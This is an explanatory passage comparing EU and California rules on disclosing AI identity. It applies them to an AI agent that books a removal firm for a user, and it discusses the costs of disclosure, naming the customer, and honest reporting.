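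The guidelines exempt messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent, even if an AI drafted them. They also exempt exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person. An agent is not exempt merely because a human could step in.

California has had a narrower law since July 2019, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law. A bill to amend it, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

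| | EU, Article 50(1) | California, section 17941 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The provider of the AI system | The person who uses the bot |
| Does an intention to deceive matter? | No | Yes |
| Which purposes it covers | Any direct interaction, with exceptions | Sales and elections |
| Must the agent name the person it represents? | Only according to the guidelines | No |

An agent that emails a hairdresser to ask for a real appointment without saying it is an AI would probably break the European rule. On a plain reading, it would not break the Californian rule, because it deceives nobody about the content of the message.

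The European Commission says the EU's disclosure rule is partly meant to help people avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. In experiments, an identity label alone has not reliably had that effect. The label is more obviously useful for the rule's other aims, such as preventing impersonation and fraud.

### An agent that books a removal firm

Suppose Maria asks her agent to find a removal firm for a Saturday and spend no more than €600. The agent phones or emails small firms, agrees a price and reports back.

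Maria already knows that the agent is an AI, so a banner repeating this would change little, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found with their campaign chatbot. The removal firm doesn't know, and a three-line email gives it few clues. Even if the firm uses an AI to answer its email, the message should still be labelled as coming from an AI, because somebody at the firm will eventually read the booking and send a van.

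The agent should identify itself in its first sentence, for example by saying that it is an AI agent calling for Maria Keller about a move on Saturday. European law requires disclosure at the start of the interaction. The evidence on how much this would hurt the agent's results is poor, because the closest field experiment tested unsolicited sales calls.

We can at least work out what a large penalty would mean. If each call succeeds with the same chance, the average number of calls needed is:

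calls needed = 1 / chance of success

Suppose a human caller succeeds half the time and so needs two calls on average. If disclosure cut that success rate by 79.7%, an agent would succeed about 10% of the time and need about ten calls. If disclosure cut it by a tenth, the agent would succeed 45% of the time and need 2.2 calls. Extra calls are almost no burden to Maria, so even a large penalty might not bother her much as long as there are enough firms in town. Most of the burden would fall on the firms, which would spend more time answering the phone.

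Price is a bigger worry for Maria. Players labelled as AI got worse terms in the bargaining game, and a removal firm might likewise hold out for more money from her agent. She could limit this by having the agent collect written quotes from several firms before it negotiates, though no experiment described here tested whether competition removes the disadvantage. Hiding the AI might save her money on one move, but a firm that found out from someone else could well trust her less than if she had told it.

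It is harder to decide from the evidence whether to name Maria. The bargaining experiment found no clear benefit from describing AI players as possible delegates, but its participants never learned the name of anyone they might be hurting. A named customer with a phone number and a sofa to move is more concrete. But a name can also reveal the customer's sex or ethnic background, and some firms may treat customers differently because of it.

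No result here shows which effect is larger. A field test could have the same agent request quotes with no name, with a name, or with a name and a promise that the customer will confirm the booking herself.

The agent has practical reasons to name her anyway, since the firm needs to know who will pay and whom to call if the van is late. The agent could say at the start only that it represents a private customer, then give her name when the firm offers a price. That would protect her privacy for longer, but it might fall short of the guidelines, which call for disclosing the person represented.

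If the person on the phone asks whether they are talking to a bot, the agent should say yes. EU law requires the truthful answer, and by then it probably does little harm. In the ad experiment, most people who asked still believed their partner was an AI after it denied it, so lying would often fail to remove the suspicion.

What an AI agent should say about its reliability depends on the listener. Suppose an agent is booking a removal firm for Maria, with a limit of €600. The firm mainly needs to know whether the agent has the authority to make a deal. The agent could say that it can accept any price up to a limit, or that Maria must approve the final booking, but revealing the €600 figure would encourage the firm to quote €600. None of the experiments tested how businesses respond to such statements.

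Maria needs to know which parts of the booking she can count on. In the game-show experiment, people relied less on weak advisors when they saw the advisors' accuracy, which suggests that the agent should show her its record on earlier bookings, if it has one. She can't judge from an overall record whether this van will come, so the agent should also distinguish what the firm confirmed from what the agent assumed. The firm agreed in writing to Saturday at 10 and a price of €560, but nobody asked whether the price includes carrying a piano down three flights of stairs.
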